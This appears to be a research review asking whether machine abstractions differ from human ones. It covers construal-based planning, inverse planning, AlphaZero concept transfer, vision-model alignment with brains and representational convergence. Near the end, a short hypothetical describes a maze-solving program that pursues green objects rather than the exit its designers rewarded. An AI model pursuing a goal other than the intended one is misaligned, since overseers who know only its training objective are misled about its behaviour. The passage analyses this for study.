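These systems show that machines can simplify their representations for a task when engineers build them to do so. It is unclear whether an ordinary language or vision model does this by itself when it plans, and whether it keeps the same details as a person. No published study seems to have tested this directly, by giving a model the mazes that Ho and colleagues used and comparing the obstacles it represents with the ones people remember.

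The closest evidence suggests that some models plan quite differently from people. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), multimodal models that solve picture mazes first convert the image into a text grid, then go through possible paths one at a time, which can take thousands of tokens. They can find the correct route this way without simplifying the maze. A planner might behave like this if it could represent everything with little effort. However, the paper examines the models' written reasoning, and the networks might be more selective internally.

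*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that, in another maze test, two newer frontier models solved 18 of 100 mazes, and none that contained a switch. The models had trouble discovering what a switch does. A model must discover a cause before it can include it in a construal, but the success rate doesn't show which known parts of a maze the model used.

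*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B as it processed descriptions of objects moving between boxes and then answered a question about what was in one of them. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the contents of the boxes from this activity. They found no consistent record of all the boxes together. The model seemed to gather information about the relevant box only after the question named it.

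This somewhat resembles the Just in Time model, since the language model can consult the earlier text when needed, as a planner can look back at the scene. But the question specified which box mattered, so the language model didn't have to work out what was relevant to a goal. Probes can also miss information that a network stores in a form they were not designed to read.

The same access to earlier text makes it hard to repeat the human experiments with a model. People in the recall test had to rely on memory because the obstacles had vanished. A model that still has the maze in its input can answer correctly about every obstacle, even those that played no part in its plan. Researchers would have to remove the maze before asking, or disrupt the model's internal record of one obstacle at a time and see whether the plan changed. They would also need to move the goal while leaving the obstacles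 in place, a comparison that has not yet been made with people.

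## Can an observer work out and understand someone else's construal?

An abstraction that differs from our own isn't alien if we can work out what it is and see why someone would use it. People have to do this with one another all the time, because nobody can see another person's construal. They can only infer it from what the person does or how the person groups and describes things.

### From an action to a goal

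Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts from actions and infers the goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) traces the formal version to papers by Baker and colleagues in 2007 and 2009, and writes it as an application of Bayes's rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal})$$

Here $P(\text{goal})$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing any action. The observer can estimate $P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$ by imagining how someone with that goal would plan. The better an action serves the goal, the more probable that action is.

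*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. Someone who wanted Korean or Lebanese food would have stopped earlier, so Alice probably prefers Mexican food. She must also have known that the Mexican truck was there. Her walk is therefore evidence about what she believes as well as what she wants.

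Computer scientists use similar reasoning in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program estimates a person's reward function from their actions. The estimate can then be used to predict what the person will do in new settings. For example, if a person avoids spinach at home, the program can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*). But standard versions of the method assume that the person plans with a complete and accurate picture of the task, apart from some random errors. This assumption is false if people plan with construals.

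### The bakery behind the unlocked building

Rane and colleagues illustrate the problem with another Alice, who is looking for coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

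The solution is to infer the reward function and the construal together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

In this formula, $\zeta$ is the route the person took, $R$ is their reward function, and $\tilde{T}$ is what they think their actions will lead to, which can differ from the real transition function $T$. The observer asks how likely the route would be if the person's reward function were $R$ and they planned as if $\tilde{T}$ were true.

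A single trip can't show whether Alice prefers fast food or doesn't know about the building, so the observer has to see her in several places. Rane and colleagues used three grids based on the notch mazes, in which blocks stood for buildings and notches for unlocked ones. A pink square stood for the bakery and a yellow square for the fast-food restaurant. In one grid, a person could reach both squares without using a notch. In the other two, the pink square could be reached only through notches. Someone who prefers pink but ignores notches will therefore go to pink once and to yellow twice.

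To illustrate how an observer could interpret this, using invented numbers, suppose people go where their plan leads 90% of the time and to the other square 10% of the time, and that all four combinations of preference and construal are equally likely at the start.

| What the person prefers and notices | Probability of going to pink in the open grid and yellow in the others |
|---|---|
| Pink, notices notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
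| Pink, ignores notches | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Yellow, notices notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Yellow, ignores notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

An observer who assumes that everyone notices the notches will compare only 0.009 with 0.081, be 90% sure that the person prefers yellow, and have to treat the visit to pink as a slip. An observer who considers all four rows will be 82% sure that the person prefers pink. This observer learns the most from the visit to pink, because it is the only one of the three visits where the person could certainly see a way to both squares.

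If people choose construals for their value, what they notice is also related to what they want. Someone who knows every unlocked building around the bakery probably has a reason to go there. An observer can allow for this by assigning some combinations in $P(R, \tilde{T})$ a higher probability than others.

In simulations, Rane and colleagues compared a program that inferred only rewards with one that inferred rewards and construals together. Each program received twelve routes, taken by four kinds of simulated walker in three grids. Both did well when the walker understood notches. When the walker preferred pink but ignored notches, the reward-only program confidently gave the wrong answer and the joint program gave the right one. The joint program had an advantage because every simulated walker matched one of its candidate combinations of rewards and construals. The simulations therefore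 support the claim that ignoring construals can cause serious mistakes more strongly than the claim that joint inference would work on real people.

### How much could the mistake matter?

Suppose a machine watches someone, infers their reward function and then acts on it. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much difference it makes to the machine's total reward whether it takes the person's construal into account:

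$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. The last part is the transition mismatch, which measures how wrong the person is about the action they misjudge most. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and expected probabilities of each possible result. If an action always works but the person expects it to fail 5% of the time, the mismatch is 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.1.

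With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.1^2} \times 0.1 = 9$$

The maximum reward in such a task is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10. In the worst case, overlooking a small misunderstanding could therefore lose the machine 90% of the available reward.

This is an upper limit on the loss, not an estimate of it, and it depends heavily on how far ahead the task extends. With a discount factor of 0.5, the machine could lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 2 from the same mismatch. The limit is also uninformative for the notch mazes. Someone who ignores a notch expects to stay where they are when they would really move through it, so the mismatch is 2, the highest possible value. With the discount factor back at 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 180, which is 18 times the most the machine could lose.

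### What people infer from a route

Rane and colleagues then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people. After watching a walker go through all three grids, participants answered two true-or-false questions about whether the walker realised they could walk through notches and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. The table shows how many participants were right about the preference.

| Walker | Correct about the preference |
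|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 99% |
| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't understand notches | 98% |
| Prefers pink, doesn't understand notches | 70% |

The reward-only program gave the wrong answer for the last walker. Only 30% of people did, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, so most people evidently allowed for what the walker had failed to notice. Across the four walkers, people's answers about preference correlated with the joint program's at 0.97 and with the reward-only program's at 0.76, but four data points are too few to conclude much from the difference. Rane and colleagues also describe participants as highly adept at judging what the walker had noticed.

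However, the instructions helped participants by explaining that notches are hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal could then seem inaccessible. The study therefore shows that people can reason about another person's construal once someone has raised the possibility, but not how often they would think of it themselves. Outside the laboratory, it is easy to forget that someone else's construal may leave something out. Rane and colleagues point out that people who don't apply for financial support may not know they are eligible, and that we shouldn't mistake this for a lack of interest.

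### Estimating what a driver pays attention to

Sometimes an observer already knows what a person wants, and needs to find out what they are paying attention to. Most drivers want to arrive without crashing, but they differ in whether they watch for ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* works backwards from the model described earlier, in which a driver chooses a construal $C$ according to its value and a bias towards or against noticing certain things. The method looks for the set of biases $\lambda$ that makes the observed driving $\zeta$ most probable:

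$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \sum_{C} P(\zeta \mid C)\, P_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$$

Since the observer can't see which construal the driver chose in the starting state $s_1$, the sum covers every construal they might have chosen.

The researchers first tried this in a simple grid. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip. A car on ice had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the method 125 trips by each driver. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars.

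The difference arises because the biases ran only from −50 to 50 points. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the chance to earn 100 more, so even a driver with a strong bias against noticing parked cars has good reason to represent one that is in the way. Drivers with very different biases therefore drive in much the same way, and an observer can't tell them apart, because behaviour is evidence of what someone attends to only if attending to something else would have changed what they did.

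The researchers also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain this kind of behaviour with an unusual reward instead. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a standard model that could include a reward for visiting ice patches, especially those between cones. The model could also make the driver more random or more short-sighted. The best imitation was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes never reached the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches between cones that the original driver crossed about equally often. The researchers chose this scene to show that such failures are possible, and a more flexible reward function might have done better.

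For a more realistic test, they chose ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, in which a driver had to yield, merge or change lanes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and 215 simulated drivers each took the place of the main driver. Their biases concerned where another vehicle was relative to their own direction of travel, how much its direction differed from theirs, and whether the two were approaching each other. Eighty nine-second trips, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to estimate a driver's biases reliably.

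To keep the calculation manageable, each simulated driver attended to only one other vehicle. A scene with 15 vehicles therefore had 15 possible construals, instead of the 32,768 there would be if drivers could attend to any combination. The method was also given the true rewards and the right list of biases, and the simulated drivers chose their construals exactly according to the model. The results show that an observer could recover people's biases if people chose construals as the simulated drivers did, but the researchers have not yet tried the method on human driving.

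*Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026) studied 18 human drivers in a driving simulator. From their speed, glances and pupil size, the researchers estimated when each driver was distracted and how much that driver valued a secondary task compared with safety. Their method detected distraction better than a common rule based on two-second glances. Some drivers were very cautious, while others gave the secondary task more weight even when they were highly distracted. However, the method used glances and pupil size as well as the drivers' actions, and it estimated how distracted they were rather than which cars they had in mind.

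### Seeing what a list has in common

An observer can find someone's categories as puzzling as their routes. Someone who hears that a neighbour has grouped together children, pets and heirlooms may not guess that the neighbour is planning for a fire, since a divorcing couple could be arguing about the same list.

In the last of his 1983 experiments, Barsalou measured how much the goal helps. He gave 24 students sets of four items and asked them to name the category. One set consisted of moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students first read a short story for each set. The one for this set was about a man named Roy who had double-crossed the Mafia and couldn't stay in Las Vegas. The stories never named the category. The table shows the results for the eight ad hoc categories.

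| Measure | Without a story | With a story |
|---|---|---|
| How easy it was to find a category (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 6.33 |
| How well the label fitted the items (1 to 7) | 3.43 | 6.08 |
| Share of attempts that produced a label | 83% | 97% |
| Different categories among 12 students' labels | almost 6 | just over 2 |

Students who hadn't read a story usually found a category, but their categories differed and they didn't think their labels fitted very well. Those who knew the goal from a story mostly found the same category. For taxonomic categories such as fruit, the stories made no difference to how easy students found the task (rated 6.94 without a story and 6.83 with one).

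The stories in the main part of the experiment seem to have helped because they were relevant, rather than because any story encourages people to see patterns. In three further sets, the words were unrelated and the stories irrelevant. Students who read those stories named a category only 14% of the time, compared with 31% for students who read none.

The students already knew that Wyoming is remote and that a person can disappear in Mexico, so to understand Roy's category they only had to learn from the story which of these facts mattered. Failing to guess the purpose behind a grouping is therefore weak evidence that the grouping is hard to understand. An observer may be unable to work out the purpose from a list of members, yet understand it immediately when someone explains it. The ability to understand the explanation matters more for deciding whether an abstraction is alien.

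### Applying someone else's label to new things

A stricter test of understanding is whether a person can apply a category to new examples. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, studied something similar with tangrams, which are made of simple geometric pieces and can look vaguely like people or animals.

The experiment included 151 pairs of people. Before meeting their partner, participants each described 20 figures. The pairs then played a game with ten other figures, each of which had two lookalikes among the original 20. One partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out. Five of the ten figures came up in every round, and the pairs gradually settled on short, shared descriptions for them. Afterwards, participants described the original 20 figures again for their partner.

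Partners described the lookalikes more similarly after the game than before, although they had never discussed these figures. The more a lookalike resembled a figure from the game, the more its description resembled the one they had used for that figure. Ji and colleagues conclude that partners had come to share a way of seeing the figures and could extend it to new ones.

But the change was small, about 0.03 on a similarity measure where identical descriptions score 1. Descriptions also converged for lookalikes of the five figures that had come up only once in the game. Ji and colleagues find evidence that the convergence was greater for the repeated figures, but the estimated difference is close to zero. Some of the convergence may have come from participants getting used to their partner's general style. Participants also wrote the second set of descriptions for their partner, so they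 may have kept seeing the figures the same way and only chosen words that their partner would understand.

### What the observers already had

All of these observers started with most of the information they needed. The people who watched the walkers could see the blocks, the notches and both coloured squares. They only had to decide which of two goals the walker preferred and whether the walker had noticed one kind of detail. With ten possible goals and 20 details that a walker might or might not notice, there would have been more than ten million combinations. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that their simple model would not be enough there.

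Other models make similar assumptions. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) points out that formal accounts of how people understand other minds generally take the other person's knowledge or beliefs as an input. In standard tests of inverse planning, researchers also list the available actions and specify the features of each. Chen, Thomas and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a language model suggest what else a person could have done.

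Their experiments were about pairs of people in everyday situations, such as two people eating from the same burrito. Suppose that fetching a knife takes 3 points of effort for anyone, and that sharing bites causes 8 points of discomfort between colleagues but only 1 between partners. Colleagues should then fetch the knife and partners should share, so an observer who sees them share can infer that they are close. If there was no knife, the observer can infer much less. The language model listed and scored such alternatives, and a model of inverse planning used the scores to infer the pair's desires, surroundings and relationship. In six experiments with 1,554 people, the combined model captured the inferences people made about these things. But a language model learns from what people write, so the alternatives it suggests are likely to be ones a person could have thought of.

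The most serious difficulty arises when the observer's list of possible explanations leaves out the right one. Under Bayes's rule, an explanation that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0, whatever the observer sees. Suppose a walker avoided certain squares because of a noise that the observer couldn't hear. No combination of goals and notches would explain the route, but the observer could still settle on whichever fitted least badly, and might even give it a high probability, as the reward-only program did with its explanation of the walker who ignored notches. An observer can therefore be confident in an explanation of someone's behaviour without having recovered their construal.

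An observer may fail to understand someone's construal because they are unfamiliar with its purpose or with the elements it is built from. Every participant in these studies could imagine having the purposes involved, such as getting coffee or escaping from the Mafia. An observer who has never considered a purpose may fail to infer it, but a sentence or two can be enough to explain it, as in Roy's story. Unfamiliar elements are harder to explain. Someone who had never heard of Wyoming or Detroit could learn that Roy was in hiding and still not see why anyone would put those places on the same list.

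## Is a difference in purpose what would make machine abstractions alien?

A machine may differ from the people trying to understand it in its purpose, in the elements it builds its abstractions from, or in both. The research on people seems to support an argument that purpose is what matters:

1. Human abstractions depend on purpose.
2. People can still understand one another's abstractions.
3. So depending on a reward does not by itself make an abstraction alien.
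4. So a difference in purpose is what would make a machine's abstractions alien.

The third step follows from the first two. If people's abstractions depend on purpose and other people understand them, then some reward-dependent abstractions are not alien. One example is enough to refute the claim that all of them are alien.

The fourth step does not follow, because a difference in purpose is not the only explanation left. In terms of $\phi^*(E, R, L)$, a machine can also differ from a person in its environment $E$ or its limits $L$. It may have different senses, have learned from different data, or work with features that no person uses.

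The first two steps give some reason to doubt the fourth, since people who understand one another often have different purposes. A student can read a story from a burglar's perspective and then think about it from a home buyer's. However, human purposes overlap a lot, and a machine's purpose could differ from ours much more than a burglar's differs from a home buyer's.

The fourth step could mean that a difference in purpose is enough to make abstractions alien, or that abstractions can't be alien without one. Different cases bear on each claim:

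| | Similar representations | Different or hard to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| **Same purpose** | Little evidence either way | A different purpose is not necessary |
| **Different purpose** | A different purpose is not enough | Purpose may be the cause, but so may something else |

No known machine abstraction is clearly beyond human understanding, so existing examples can only show what makes abstractions different from human ones or hard for people to learn.

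### New ideas from AlphaZero

In chess, people and machines have nearly the same purpose. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, yet much of what it learned is familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play or represent positions as people do.

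Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what AlphaZero had learned and people had not. Its network represents each position as a long list of numbers $z_i$. Schut and colleagues describe a concept as a list of weights $v_i$, and measure how strongly a position expresses the concept by the sum

$$v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 + v_3 z_3 + \dots$$

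Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and looked for a small set of weights that gave the preferred continuation the higher score at every step. They also looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation the lower score, since a good plan may work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

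Many concepts found this way could be ones that people already know, or could apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. Before training, this version had to choose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions, and it had to improve after training on other examples of the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than from its activity in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

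Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
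| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with this mix of rises and falls the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than they report. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge, although players at this level already look for such moves.

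One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster given it moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can then give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 points together. Without the pawn push, the same sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of the four new ones after studying it.

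Good players know every part of this plan. The new element was combining them in a position where doing so goes against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have strong expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

They also suggest that AlphaZero and human players have slightly different purposes. AlphaZero's training rewarded the best possible play, whereas a person plays to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time. But the grandmasters only had to find the best continuation in each puzzle, which removes most of this difference, and they still missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first. Habits from tournament play may have contributed, but nearly the same purpose still seems to have led to different abstractions.

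### Hard to find, but possible to learn

The grandmasters seem to have learned some of the concepts, even though they had only four examples of each, limited time and no explanation. Those concepts, at least, are hard and unfamiliar but not beyond human reach.

The study can't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are like this. The researchers selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, and considered only those they could express as a simple weighted sum. If AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn, this method would probably have missed or discarded them. The participants were among the best players in the world, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary player could learn.

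Understanding a plan is also easier than finding it. After seeing one of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". A person may understand every step of a plan and why it works, but be unable to search through enough continuations to find it. In that case, the machine's advantage is its capacity for search rather than a concept the person lacks.

Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), describes its results as evidence of alien thinking. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity of each layer of a network that plays at grandmaster level. The classifiers were right 70–85% of the time in the early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network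 represents chess as people do in its early layers but not in its late ones.

The scores may simply be falling because the early layers have to describe the board and the late ones settle on a move. Once the network has used its information about the centre to compare moves, it may no longer need to keep that information in a form that a simple classifier can read. A person who has decided to move a knight may also have stopped thinking about the centre. The falling scores show that these six concepts become harder to detect, but not that people could never understand whatever replaces them.

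### Image classifiers that drifted away from human vision

The task of naming the object in a photograph has also stayed the same while the machines performing it have changed. For years, networks that were better at this task were also better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to images. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship has reversed. They compared networks by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As accuracy rose to about 70%, the best models of the monkey's brain improved until they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among networks with accuracy above that level, the match got worse.

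Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, for which they tested several hundred networks. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a much weaker network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also studied which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a photograph they considered most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The network that matched people best accounted for about half the variation in their highlights, and more accurate networks accounted for less. Some relied on background textures or watermarks.

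A difference in purpose can't easily explain the reversal. The networks in the larger comparison were all last trained on the same task, naming the objects in ImageNet, so any difference from the purpose of human vision was the same for accurate and inaccurate networks. Yet as accuracy increased, the match with the monkeys and people first rose and then fell. Something else must have changed, such as the networks' size, their earlier training, or their ability to exploit details that people ignore. Linsley and colleagues looked for the cause among these design choices, but none explained the differences between the more accurate networks.

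The drift can also be reversed. When the researchers trained networks to name objects while relying on the parts of the image that people had highlighted, the networks came to use more human-like features and better predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons. The original networks could evidently represent these features, but their training had not favored them. Some of the features they used instead are easy to understand. People can see how a watermark might help to identify a photograph, even if they would never think of using it.

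Newer results cast some doubt on the decline itself. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The match improved as training used more data and computation, and then levelled off. They summarised the trend with a curve of the form

$$S = E - A\,(X + c)^{-\alpha}$$

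where $S$ is the match with the brain, $X$ is the amount of data, the amount of computation or the size of the network, and the other letters are constants. With positive constants, this curve rises towards a ceiling $E$ and can never fall, so it could not have described a decline. However, networks that the researchers had not used to fit the curve also followed it, which they would not have done if the match had dropped sharply.

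The measure may also be too coarse to show whether better classifiers are moving away from human vision or have only stopped approaching it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, by the main method Gokce and colleagues use, the best networks now predict one person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain does. Many quite different networks get nearly the same score.

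### Which one is the odd one out?

Researchers can compare how people and machines group things by showing them three objects and asking which is least like the others. Whether two objects go together can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, because both are food, but not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. In the main collection of human answers, more than 12,000 people made 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects.

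In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues derived the same kind of choices from a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They then looked for the dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that best explained each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The two patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55, so they share about 30% of their variation.

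Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while more of the network's concerned what they look like or mixed the two, even though the network's task was to name things. People and the network also often picked the same odd one out for different reasons.

Raters found only six of the network's 70 dimensions unclear, compared with five of the 68 human ones. But some of their interpretations were misleading. One dimension seemed to be about animals, yet it was also strong for cages and mesh and weak for some pictures of animals. Someone who saw only its strongest examples would think they understood it and then make wrong predictions about new pictures.

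Language models also make choices that resemble people's. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices from models trained on text or on text and images. They explained the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. They found that the models resembled people in fundamental ways, but not completely.

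Some of the differences are easy to describe. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people pair "cat" with "meow", which is associated with cats, while language models pair it with "rat", which is the same type of thing. The examples are too few to establish a rule, but people can understand either pairing without special training.

### Where the training objective leaves a mark

The clearest difference between people and vision models concerns broad categories. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people three kinds of odd-one-out question and compared the most common human answers with those of several models. Guessing would match the most common human answer 33% of the time. They then trained the models further on a large set of simulated human judgments.

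| Objects in the question | Models at first | After further training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models did best where the question was closest to their training. One of them represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. This makes sense for a model trained only to give each picture the right label. That training required distinguishing lizards from leaves, but didn't reward representing lizards as more like dogs than like leaves. Whether something is an animal matters for many human purposes. After the further training, the model represented lizards as more similar to other animals.

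The models had also learned from different objectives, such as labelling images, matching them with captions, or finding structure in unlabelled images. Before the further training, they represented the relations between images quite differently from one another, especially those trained to label images, but afterwards they were much more alike. The objective therefore affects which abstractions a model forms, as expected if abstractions are reward-relative. The further training changed both the models' data and their objective, so we can't tell from the improvement how much each contributed.

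Something similar may happen in language models. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two concepts was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 everyday concepts. Models with additional training in following instructions matched people clearly better than those without it. Model size, measured in parameters, made little difference.

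Some of the difference between the models could come from how well they took the test, rather than from how they represent a lion or a banjo. They had to answer a written question, and a model that has learned to follow instructions is more likely to answer the question it was asked. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that training a model to serve people's purposes gives it more human concepts.

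Training on text also leaves gaps that have more to do with the senses than with purpose. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two early ChatGPT models rated 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features such as emotion, but less well on features that people know through their senses or movement. The newer model, which was also trained on images, came closer to people on visual features and some related ones, such as touch. This pattern is hard to attribute to a difference in purpose, since both models were trained to do much the same thing with words.

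### Does the world pull learners together?

Perhaps capable learners end up with similar abstractions whatever their purpose, because they are all learning about the same world. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, models become more alike as they become more capable, even if their designs, data and objectives differ. The world has a structure that does not depend on anyone's goals. Feathers go with wings, for example, and any learner that has to predict a wide range of things will do better if it captures such regularities. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides some of the best evidence. It examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that the networks shared a common set. These shared dimensions also best matched human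 brain activity, and fewer than ten per network were enough to preserve most of its resemblance to the brain. Gokce and colleagues likewise found that different designs vary widely in how well they match the brain after a little training, but become much more similar after a lot of it. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without any human examples. If this view is right, a machine with a very different purpose would still share much of its picture of the world with us, which would give people a good starting point for understanding the rest.

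Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that large models can look similar partly by chance. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, they corrected for this by comparing each similarity score with scores from shuffled data. After this correction, the tendency of larger models to be more alike largely disappeared on measures of overall similarity, but it remained on measures of whether models agree about each item's nearest neighbours. So two models may agree that a beagle is most like other hounds but disagree about how far beagles are from lizards. This fits the finding that vision models have most trouble with broad categories.

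The correction may have hidden some of the agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the trend can disappear because of how the correction handles the search for the best-matching layers of two models. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question. They also find that a model's training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably when the model is retrained from scratch. On this account, how models converge depends partly on their objective.

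Similar designs can also produce similarities between models that have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored only 0.612. The trained models were most alike in how they represented the input text, and much less alike in the later processing that led to their answers. Planning belongs to that later processing, so similar representations of the input may be weak evidence that two systems would form the same construal.

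A model could also resemble people because it learned from data they made, rather than because every capable learner would form the same abstractions. People took the photographs, chose their subjects and wrote the text, so the training data already reflect human purposes. AlphaZero is the best counterexample, since it learned without human games, but chess is a small domain whose pieces and rules people invented.

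There is also the least evidence about the cases where purpose should matter most. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly studied convergence in vision and language, and have hardly explored it in models that predict the effects of actions. Odd-one-out questions are similarly limited because they don't involve a goal. They measure general categories, on which even tree experts with different jobs largely agree. People and machines could give the same answers about a couch, a dog and a coffee table, but still represent different things when they had to move the table.

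### What a system is trained for and what it pursues

Most of the comparisons between different purposes are comparisons between training objectives, and a system need not pursue the objective it was trained on. A network that labels photographs does not choose actions to achieve anything, so it has a purpose only in a loose sense. When two such networks form similar representations despite different training objectives, this is only indirect evidence about how agents with different goals would represent things.

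A system that acts may pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Suppose a program learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always green. It may have learned to find the exit or to find green things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with a red exit and a green obstacle, a program that seeks green things would represent the obstacle as its destination. An observer who knew only the training objective would think the program had the same purpose as a person in the maze, and would find its abstractions baffling until they learned what it was pursuing.

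A language model learns to predict text, which is not what people are usually trying to do. But when someone asks it which of two things is more like a third, it may well be doing the same thing as a person who answers that question. Whether its purpose differs from the person's therefore depends on whether we go by its training objective or by what it is doing at that moment. AlphaZero is easier to classify because it explicitly searches for sequences of moves that lead to a win.

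### Purpose, capacity and building blocks

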